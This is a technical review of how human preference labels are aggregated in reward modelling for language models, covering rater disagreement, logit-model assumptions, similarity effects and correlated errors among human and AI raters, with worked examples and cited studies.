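Labels can also conflict because raters were given different instructions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 52 per cent for one trained only on the helpfulness labels.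 A model trained on both did so on 25 per cent, a compromise that neither group of labels was collected to measure.

### Majorities and averages

A developer might want the score to reflect the average utility that raters get from a response. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant advises college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 for the rest. Average utility rises by 1.2, but four in five labels favour the response without it. If low-income students gained only 2 units, average utility would fall by 0.4, but error-free raters would give the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities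 from comparisons alone.

Even when raters disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses and meet a mild further condition. In the grant example, the deviations are not identically distributed, because users differ greatly over the grant information and much less over other content.

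Under logit noise, labels carry some information about how strongly people feel, but not enough for pooled labels to rank options reliably by their average value. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse tastes, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count. A rater with a gap of 3 chooses her favourite 95 per cent of the time and a rater with a gap of 1 does so 73 per cent of the time, so two mild preferences outweigh one that is three times as strong. According to a plain-language summary of *The Sign Estimator*, the standard fit likewise gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

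Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose replacing the usual training loss with one that counts only whether the model predicts each label correctly. They prove that this recovers the order of average utilities under mild assumptions. In simulations with artificial personas, the new loss reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. The assumptions must exclude cases like the Pell Grants, though, since no method can get all such cases right.

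### One label for each pair

Voting theorists would object to B's victory because A beats every rival in a majority vote. They call such a candidate a Condorcet winner, and many of them require a voting rule to choose it whenever one exists. Standard reward training is not guaranteed to do so. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why it still works well in practice, based on how developers collect labels.

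They assume that exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Every share $p_{ab}$ is then 0 or 1, so a response's total wins equal the number of rivals it beats. A response that beats all its rivals has more wins than any other and gets the highest score. If the labels are consistent with a single ranking, the fitted scores reproduce it. The failures can arise when several raters label the same pair, because a response can then gain extra wins by beating one rival by a wide margin, as B does against C.

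However, the theorem concerns the labels that developers happen to collect, not what most raters want. Suppose a developer gives each of the three pairs in the example to one rater drawn at random. B beats both rivals and comes first 49 per cent of the time. A does so only 26 per cent of the time, even though most raters prefer it to each alternative. In the remaining 25 per cent, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score.

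A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If a thousand prompts each offer the same three kinds of response, with one label per pair, a model that distinguishes these kinds will fit the overall shares of 51, 51 and 100 per cent and again rank B first. The guarantee helps only if the model can score each prompt's responses separately.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", since developers collect single labels to save money. For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they suggest training only on the majority verdict. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is Copeland's voting rule, and A wins. This rule ignores the size of each majority, so everyone's preference for B over C counts no more than a bare majority's would.

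Sometimes the majority preferences do not form a ranking. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Any set of scores contradicts at least one of these majorities.

### Why pairs do not reveal the mix of raters

Developers could decide how to weigh different groups of raters if they knew which groups existed, but pairwise labels may not show this. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof. Half the raters weight the features of a response by $w$ and the other half by $-w$. For a pair whose features differ by $z$, the share who choose the first response is

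$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w\cdot z)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-w\cdot z)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$. Every pair splits evenly, whatever $w$ is. Two camps with passionate and opposite tastes thus produce the same labels as a population that does not care.

Asking raters to choose among three responses can distinguish raters who are split from raters who are indifferent. Suppose half the raters value long, medium and short responses at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. Only 12 per cent will choose the medium response, compared with 33 per cent of indifferent raters. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from econometrics that one three-way choice per rater identifies the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited raters and sufficiently varied responses. They also tested three-way choices on simulated raters of three types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Their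 method correctly predicted the choices of the two opposite types 52 and 55 per cent of the time with pairwise labels, and 58 per cent of the time for each with three-way choices. Models trained with knowledge of each rater's type were correct 76 and 77 per cent of the time, so in practice the method fell far short of the full theoretical gain.

Developers could instead collect many varied pairs from each rater and estimate her tastes separately. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features the reward model uses, so this is expensive for a large model.

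An even split may also arise because raters have no preference and pick a response only because the interface requires one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices identify only the average lean towards one response. If 60 per cent of raters choose the first response, for example, it could be that 20 per cent prefer it and the other 80 per cent have no preference and choose at random.

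Two changes to data collection would help. If the same rater labels a pair twice, a rater with a settled preference will usually repeat her choice. Let $D_{\text{different}}$ be the probability that labels from two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the probability that two labels from one rater do. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2},$$

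where $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement between raters. If an even split reflects two firmly opposed camps, different raters disagree half the time, the same rater never disagrees with herself, and $\tau$ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, both probabilities are one half and $\tau$ is zero. Repeats cannot distinguish a rater who wavers between two options from one who has no preference, so developers also need to let raters decline to choose. The result assumes that a rater's two labels are independent given her tastes. If she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, she will look more decided than she is.

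### Answers without a settled preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Psychologists have found that people often work out what they prefer only when asked, so their choices depend on the wording. For example, people choose differently when given a "90% survival rate" than when given a "10% mortality rate", although the two convey the same information.

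Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference data have the same problem, and that developers should find out whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four kinds of rater response, illustrated here with scores one rater gave the same model output on different occasions.

| Kind of response | What produces it | Example | Suggested treatment |
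|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
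| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task or does not pay attention | A response that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, allowing for differences between people |

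The scores come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20 per cent). In a pool of about 44,000 such pairs, the figure was 55 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs they count.

They then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the language model were all identical but the scores differed by 15 points or more. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These cases include only inconsistent ratings, so we cannot infer that 57 per cent of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference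 about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because of how they had defined the category.

PluriHarms asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, yet a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse, but in 8 per cent of cases raters scored it as less harmful than the other by more than 15 points.

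Such inconsistency matters for pooling if it tends to run in one direction. On two similar questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but their differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. On the reactor prompts, 24 per cent of raters differed by that much, and the average fell from 80 to 65, a gap that more raters would not have removed.

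Both datasets contain ratings rather than comparisons. A person may score the same answer 87 one day and 54 the next because she uses the scale differently, yet prefer it to the same rival both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering the survey questions Converse studied, and that many judgements of clear differences in quality rest on stable preferences. They think the problem is most serious for value-laden judgements, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

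### Inconsistent raters and the harm labels

In PluriHarms, more inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65, and raters with below-median inconsistency gave scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. If inconsistency were neutral noise, inconsistent raters' scores would be more scattered than the others' but have the same average, so removing these raters would affect the precision of the overall average without tending to raise or lower it. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

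The correlation is more informative than the reversed verdicts, because removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. A correlation this strong means that the less consistent raters tended to be more lenient. A developer who pools everyone's ratings therefore gets a more permissive standard than one who pools only the consistent raters' ratings, and collecting more ratings would not remove the difference.

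Part of the correlation could come from guessing on a bounded scale. Someone who answered at random would average 50, so if careful raters averaged 70, guessing would lower the mean as well as increase the scatter. But to produce a 13-point gap, the inconsistent half would have to guess about two-thirds of the time while the others never did.

Filtering does not show that the stricter raters are right. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to a baseline for that rater. A rater who gives every privacy question a high score therefore looks consistent, while one who carefully separates harmless questions from dangerous ones may look inconsistent, and the baseline may not fully correct for this. Consistent raters may also share a bias, or just have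 a lower tolerance for risk. In that case, filtering changes whose ratings count, and the 18.6 per cent measures how much the result depends on which raters are included.

Ghafouri and colleagues also could not identify inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting these raters would produce better reward models.

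### The reply that an unstable choice is a weak preference

Defenders of the logit model can answer that it does not require people to be consistent. On their view, a rater who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a real but weak preference for A, which the model represents as a scaled utility gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. They can treat a preference that she constructs on the spot as another draw from a distribution of perceived utilities, as in Thurstone's model.

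Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences, where a rater's choices vary because different legitimate considerations come to mind. She may find a response about Kanye West balanced or evasive depending on which considerations she has in mind, and a developer can learn something about her values from how often she approves of it. They agree that training on such a preference can be defensible. They reject the reading for non-attitudes, where no preference lies behind the variation, and for choices that vary with surface wording or the order of presentation. They think developers still need to tell these cases apart when a model includes a reliability score for each rater.

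The two exceptions affect pairwise labels quite differently. Non-attitudes that amount to coin tosses shrink the estimated gap between two responses without changing which one leads, as any other careless answers would.

Order and wording can do more harm. Suppose a rater has no preference but always picks the response on the left, and A appears there 75 per cent of the time. Her labels give the same gap of 1.1 as a real but weak preference for A. Developers can remove this effect by randomising the order, but they can't remove the effect of surface wording that way, because wording is part of the response that the reward model learns to score.

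## When the error depends on which responses are compared

Even raters who share one settled preference and have no common bias can mislead a reward model. The logit model assumes that a rater's error on one response is unrelated to her error on the other, so a given utility gap always produces the same split of labels. The assumption of unrelated errors is least plausible when the two responses are nearly identical, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a chatbot's responses may often be very close to each other.

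### Debreu's objection

Luce's axiom holds that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, and usually retell Debreu's objection to it with buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. A blue bus is then added that is identical except for its paint. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses. But under Luce's axiom the car and the red bus must keep equal shares, and the two buses are equally good, so each option gets a third and the share of commuters who drive falls from a half to a third.

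In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that preferences over text violate the axiom because almost any message has near-equivalents. In one experiment, each query offered one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller answers from GPT-4. Although a large majority of raters preferred the fuller answers, the learned reward function scored the short ones higher. As with the buses, if 70 per cent of raters want a full answer and divide evenly among the three, each full answer gets about 23 per cent of the choices and the short one gets 30 per cent. When each query offered only one answer of each kind, the reward function ranked them correctly.

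### The rule for pairs

With only two responses on offer, there is no third option to add or remove. The logit model still restricts what raters can do, because each response has a single score. If $p_{AB}$ is the share of raters who choose A over B, then

$$\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}}=\log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}+\log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}.$$

The logit model requires log-odds to add up along a chain of comparisons. Debreu's example of two recordings of one piece of music shows how this can fail. Suppose listeners split evenly when they compare either recording with a different piece. Additivity then implies that they also split evenly between the two recordings. But if one recording is slightly cleaner, nearly everyone may choose it, because the recordings differ in nothing else.

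### How similarity inflates a gap

Correlated errors produce this pattern. Let the two errors be normal with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Their difference has variance $1+1-2\rho$, so

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. As the correlation rises, more of the error cancels and the same gap becomes easier to see. The table shows this for a true gap of 0.5.

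| Correlation between errors | Share choosing the better response | Gap in a Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 2.81 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the fitted gap is more than twice what it would be for unrelated responses.

Suppose that A and B are near-copies with a correlation of 0.8, that C is unrelated to both, and that A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5. Adding the gaps that the logit model fits to the A-B and B-C comparisons gives A a lead of 1.87 over C, which implies that 87 per cent of raters will choose A, but only 76 per cent will. Replacing the logistic curve with another would not help, because A leads C by more than it leads B, yet wins less often against C. That is impossible under any model with one score per response and independent, identically distributed errors.

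The fitted scores can even rank two responses in the wrong order when raters have not compared them directly. Suppose A again leads its near-copy B by 0.5, but C leads B by 0.8, so C is truly better than A. Raters choose A over B 79 per cent of the time and C over B 71 per cent of the time. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted scores put A ahead of C by 0.38.

### Additivity in votes on chatbots

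Testing the rule requires repeated labels on every pair in a chain, so it cannot be done with datasets that have one label per pair, or for chains that include a pair nobody compared. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, show that when raters compare all pairs of $n$ items $k$ times each, the smallest detectable departure from a generalized Thurstone model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$.

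Chatbot Arena does have such labels, because its items are whole language models, which are compared with each other thousands of times. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models. They sorted pairs by relatedness before looking at the votes, then estimated a multiplier $k$ for each kind of pair, where the log-odds equal $k$ times the score gap. For unrelated models, $k$ is 1 by definition. It was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. All three 95 per cent intervals excluded 1. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of the decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent.

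A simpler check gave similar results. The researchers compared the log-odds in direct votes between two models with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. Among unrelated models, the direct log-odds rose almost one for one with the implied log-odds (a slope of 0.99), so the logistic curve fits these votes well. Among related models, the slope was 1.28 for versions and 1.23 for sizes.

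The distortion is much milder than in the worked example. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted share of 55 per cent to 57 per cent, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 if errors on unrelated models are uncorrelated. The figure for versions is based on only 17 pairs, and it falls to 1.21 when the analysis includes ties. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with wider intervals. Correcting for relatedness hardly changed the leaderboard, because about 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models.

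In the 2025 votes, similarity of wording predicted the effect so well that knowing which models were related added little. Similarity of meaning predicted it less well. These results fit the idea that raters judge near-copies on the few details that differ.

### One prompt or many

A language model's Arena score covers many prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Additivity can fail across prompts even when every single choice follows the logit model. Suppose that chatbot A's score is 1 higher than B's on every prompt, and that C's score is 3 higher than A's on half the prompts and 3 lower on the rest. Overall, A beats C 50 per cent of the time and B beats C 45 per cent of the time. Adding the log-odds of A over C and C over B predicts that A beats B 55 per cent of the time, but A actually beats B 73 per cent of the time.

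Bakshi and colleagues gave each model separate scores for 20 topics, and the multipliers did not disappear, although topics are a coarse substitute for prompts. They also ran a version of the bus test, using four language models as raters and 200 prompts. They replaced an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of one of the other two, which should take votes mostly from the copied answer. Across all prompts it did, and the log-odds of the uncopied answer over the copied one rose by 0.10. Within prompts the rise was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero, though two of the four raters showed a clear effect.

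The most relevant human evidence comes from an older dataset of preferences between summaries, in which Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model. The effect did not hold up in the training portion alone, and they only hypothesise that it occurs in reward modelling.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested a weaker condition that holds whenever errors are independent and identically distributed, whatever the shape of the curve. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The researchers had seven language models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They found violations too large to be explained by sampling noise, even when the wording and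 order of the question were held fixed. They attribute these violations to several competing orderings within each model, but also list correlated noise as a possible cause. Human raters may behave differently.

### Uneven care and repeated labels

The rationality parameter $\lambda$ can also vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose that raters judge everyday questions with $\lambda=2$ and technical ones with $\lambda=0.5$. A true gap of 1 then produces an 88 per cent majority on an everyday question and a 62 per cent majority on a technical one, and the reward model learns gaps of 2 and 0.5. Accurate labels do not show that raters were careful, because the responses may have differed enough in quality to make the choice easy. In an example from Sun and colleagues with normally distributed utilities, raters label 67.5 per cent of pairs correctly when $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of utility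 is 1, and about 78 per cent when it is 2, whether the increase comes from more careful raters or from a wider spread of quality among the responses.

The logit loss treats every label as having an independent error. If a rater's errors are instead lasting opinions of particular responses, asking her about the same pair ten times produces the same answer ten times. Ten labels from each of 100 raters then provide only as much information as 100 independent labels. If 60 per cent of the raters prefer one response, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20, rather than the 0.065 that 1,000 independent labels would give. The estimate itself does not change, provided that every rater contributes equally.

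### What a good fit proves

A noise model's good fit to the labels can be weak evidence for it. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) consider any finite game with known payoffs and any pattern of behaviour in which players use every action at least occasionally. They prove that some errors with mean zero make this pattern a quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must instead have the same distribution for every action. The model excludes some behaviour only when we impose both restrictions or add others.

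In their construction, the two options' errors have identical distributions, but dependence between the errors is enough to make the worse option usually come out ahead. The better option is worth 1 and the worse option 0. The better option's error is uniform between −6 and 6. The worse option's error is the same number plus 1.2, minus 12 if the total exceeds 6, so both errors are uniform over the same range. Nine times in ten there is nothing to subtract, and the worse option comes out ahead by 0.2.

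Haile and colleagues note that their theorem covers a person choosing alone, as in this example. If we know only that a rater's errors average zero and have the same distribution for both responses, we cannot infer which response is better from the split of labels on one pair. In reward modelling the utilities are unknown too, so even the strict logit model fits any split on a single pair.

The theorem allows a new error distribution for every game. If the distribution instead stays fixed across choice sets, noisy choice is testable. For example, removing one option must then never make a person less likely to choose another. The commuters in the bus example meet this condition but violate the logit model's stricter one.

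Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded to an earlier draft by restricting the choice rule directly so that people choose better options more often. This holds if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Correlated normal errors with equal variances meet this condition. They distort the size of the gap between two responses, but the majority still favours the better one.

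When researchers hold the errors fixed, the results are mixed. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) reports on a series of matching-pennies games, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. It rejects quantal response for the subjects as a group but fails to reject it for more than half of them individually. People may each follow the rule with different errors, although a test on one person's choices is also less likely to detect a violation.

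### Looser models

Economists have several models that drop the independence assumption. A probit model with correlated errors generalises the normal example above. A nested logit puts similar options into groups, and for two options from the same group it reduces to the multiplier $k$ that Bakshi and colleagues estimated. A mixed logit lets the weights $w$ that people put on features vary across the population. If rater $a$ labels several pairs, and $z_{at}$ is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses in pair $t$, the probability of all her labels together is

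$$\int\prod_t\sigma(w\cdot z_{at})\,dF(w),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of weights. Because $w$ stays the same across her labels, the model allows for repeated labels from one rater. It also allows for similarity, since raters' differing tastes for a feature cancel when both responses have it. Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any model in which people maximise a randomly varying utility.

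This flexibility makes the models harder to estimate. A 79 per cent share could reflect a gap of 0.5 with a correlation of 0.8, or a gap of 1.12 with no correlation. According to Bakshi and colleagues, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise data cannot identify the full correlation structure, so more comparisons do not fully resolve the ambiguity. On Arena votes, models that had to learn from the votes alone which pairs needed a correction barely improved on Bradley-Terry. A correction with six extra parameters, based on which language models were related, predicted new votes better, but mostly because it predicted ties better.

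### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues offer defenders a way to accept much of this, with their argument that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Formally, it has to satisfy

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0$$

for any two prompts and responses, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r$ the true one. The learned reward may then stretch or compress the true one as long as it preserves the order. They even propose replacing Bradley-Terry with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether each response won its comparison, without looking at its rival.

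A correct order is enough for choosing the best of several responses, because the response with the highest true reward also has the highest learned reward, whether the gap between it and the next is 0.57 or 1.30. But their argument that labels reveal the order assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the true gap. Accuracy also depends on how similar the responses are, and the order can then be wrong for responses that raters never compared, as in the example where A overtook C and best-of-$N$ selection would pick A.

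The size of score gaps matters as well as their order when developers trade reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal policy multiplies the original model's odds between two responses by $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is their score gap and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the same solution with $1/\beta$.) In the example of everyday and technical questions, the true gap is always 1, but the fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5. If the original model gives the better response half the time and $\beta=1$, training raises this to 88 per cent on everyday questions and 62 per cent on technical ones, an average of 75. With equal gaps for both kinds of question, the same total drift would have produced the better response 79 per cent of the time. Although the reward model ranked every pair correctly, training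 changed the policy too much on everyday questions and too little on technical ones.

Wrong gaps can also make a harmful change look beneficial. Suppose that a new writing habit improves responses by 0.5 on 40 per cent of prompts and worsens them by 0.5 on the rest, for an average loss of 0.1. If raters saw near-copies with a correlation of 0.8 on the first group and unrelated responses on the second, the average fitted gain would be 0.18, and a developer who had to adopt the habit everywhere or not at all would adopt it.

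Without any penalty, the ideal policy always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so knowing the order of the scores is again enough. With a penalty, the harm depends on the size of the distortion. Training with $\beta=5$ multiplies the scaled gap between two responses by five. If the multiplier of 1.17 from the summaries applied to a scaled gap of 0.4, training would raise the better response's share from 50 to 91 per cent, compared with 88 per cent without the distortion.

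## How far raters err together

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk correctly noted in September 2026 that nobody had directly measured how closely human preference raters' errors are related, so the earlier examples used assumed figures. The nearest evidence concerns AI models acting as raters and people's reactions to particular features of responses.

### Why agreement is not enough

To measure an error correlation, researchers need labels from different raters on the same pairs and an independent way of knowing which response is better. The rate at which raters agree can't replace that independent check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from visitors to a public site for comparing AI models that can search the web, then had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, experts and visitors agreed 68 per cent of the time. Two raters who are each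 right 80 per cent of the time and err independently would agree that often, since both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent. Two raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time and have an error correlation of 0.33 would also agree 68 per cent of the time.

Many preference datasets lack even the repeated labels. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets in which different groups of raters had judged the same pairs. PRISM was unsuitable because only one person took part in each conversation, and HelpSteer2 contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. MultiPref was more suitable because two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 per cent of them.

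On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two pairs chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these comparisons. Jha concludes that the choice of raters matters for individual labels, but chance alone could produce a figure this high. If 82 per cent of all raters favoured one response in every comparison and everyone judged independently, two pairs from the same population would also contradict each other on 9 per cent of the comparisons where each pair was unanimous.

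A better test, which MultiPref's labels allow, is to check whether raters agree more often with members of their own group than with members of the other. If they do, the members of each group share something besides the responses themselves that affects their labels. The test would still miss a bias that all four raters share, and the dataset has no verified answers that could reveal one.

### Nine AI raters

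*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the fullest measurement of error correlation. Nine AI models from seven developers classified pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people had classified each pair. Kohli used 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets, with equal numbers on which people had disagreed a little, moderately and a lot, and counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human answer.

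On the first dataset, MNLI, the models were wrong between 28 and 36 per cent of the time. For each of the 36 pairings of models, Kohli calculated the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two records of right and wrong answers. If two raters each err 30 per cent of the time, independently, they are both wrong on 9 per cent of questions. With a phi of 0.39, they are both wrong on 17 per cent. The 36 coefficients ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391. The effective number of raters is then

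$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18,$$

with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They gave a unanimous answer to 319 questions, and 9 per cent of those answers were wrong.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. To estimate how well independent raters would have done, Kohli sorted the questions into three bands by how much people had disagreed, measured each model's pattern of mistakes within each band, and simulated votes that followed those patterns but were otherwise independent. The simulated majority was right about 94 per cent of the time.

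| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective number of nine raters | Majority right | Best single model right | Predicted for independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last row matters most for reward modelling, because the task in RewardBench is to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The models were far more accurate on that task, but their errors were more closely correlated.

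On MNLI, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different developers helped very little, since the three most closely correlated pairs were all of models from different developers. More sophisticated ways of counting votes did not make up for the correlation either. The best stable method closed 11 per cent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on one dataset, and less on the others.

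### Shared difficulty

Raters may err on the same questions simply because some questions are hard. Kohli tested this by randomly reassigning each model's errors to questions within the same difficulty band, so a model that had made 150 errors on the hardest third of questions still had 150 there. Any correlation that remains after this shuffling must come from differences between the bands. Over 10,000 shuffles, the mean correlation was 0.060, and none came close to the observed 0.391.

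However, the bands are a rough measure of difficulty because they depend on how much people disagreed. A question that people find easy and models find hard goes into the easy band. Using ten bands instead of three raised the share of the MNLI accuracy gap that difficulty explained from 6.8 to only 13.5 per cent. The test shows that difficulty, as Kohli measured it, is not the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the models share a misconception or just have trouble with the same awkward sentences.

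Kohli's result counts against independence given the right answer, which is the version Condorcet's theorem needs, but not against independence given the question. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer each time to the same question, so fixing the question leaves hardly any randomness to correlate.

### The figures for people

Kohli also reports effective numbers for people of 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three ChaosNLI datasets, which correspond to correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to AI raters. But instead of comparing real pairs of people, Kohli drew ten labels for each question from the overall distribution of human answers and treated them as coming from ten interchangeable raters. Such raters are independent given the question by construction, so their errors can correlate only because some questions divide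 people more than others. If people with the same training or background tend to make the same mistakes, random draws from everyone's answers would not reveal it.

A more basic limitation of the ChaosNLI results is that the human majority defines the truth. If 60 people in 100 misread a sentence in the same way, the misreading becomes the right answer, and a rater who avoids it is marked wrong. The results therefore can't reveal a bias that most people share, and AI raters that have picked it up look accurate. The method may even record good judgement as a shared mistake. On the 51 MNLI questions that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35 per cent of people had agreed with the models. RewardBench avoids this problem because its answers were fixed in advance, but Kohli has no human figure for that task.

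Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the work to 32 models and compared them with the full split of human answers as well as with the majority. When errors were counted against a single right answer, the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine models. They estimated the split of human answers as accurately as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. Their departures from that split were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. A panel's effective number therefore depends on the measure. Accuracy in estimating the split is the most relevant measure for reward modelling, because the share of raters who prefer a response determines the fitted score gap. Li and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited models of the same kind would raise the effective number on this measure to 4.0 at most. The human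 panels used for comparison are again simulated with independent draws.

### Length, lists and citations

Researchers can also look directly for biases that would make people err together. Votes on public sites suggest that people favour longer responses. Miroyan and colleagues added response features to a Bradley-Terry model of about 12,000 votes and found a coefficient of 0.334 for length. One unit of their normalised length difference would therefore turn an even split into 58 to 42 in favour of the longer response. The coefficient was 0.156 for simple factual questions.

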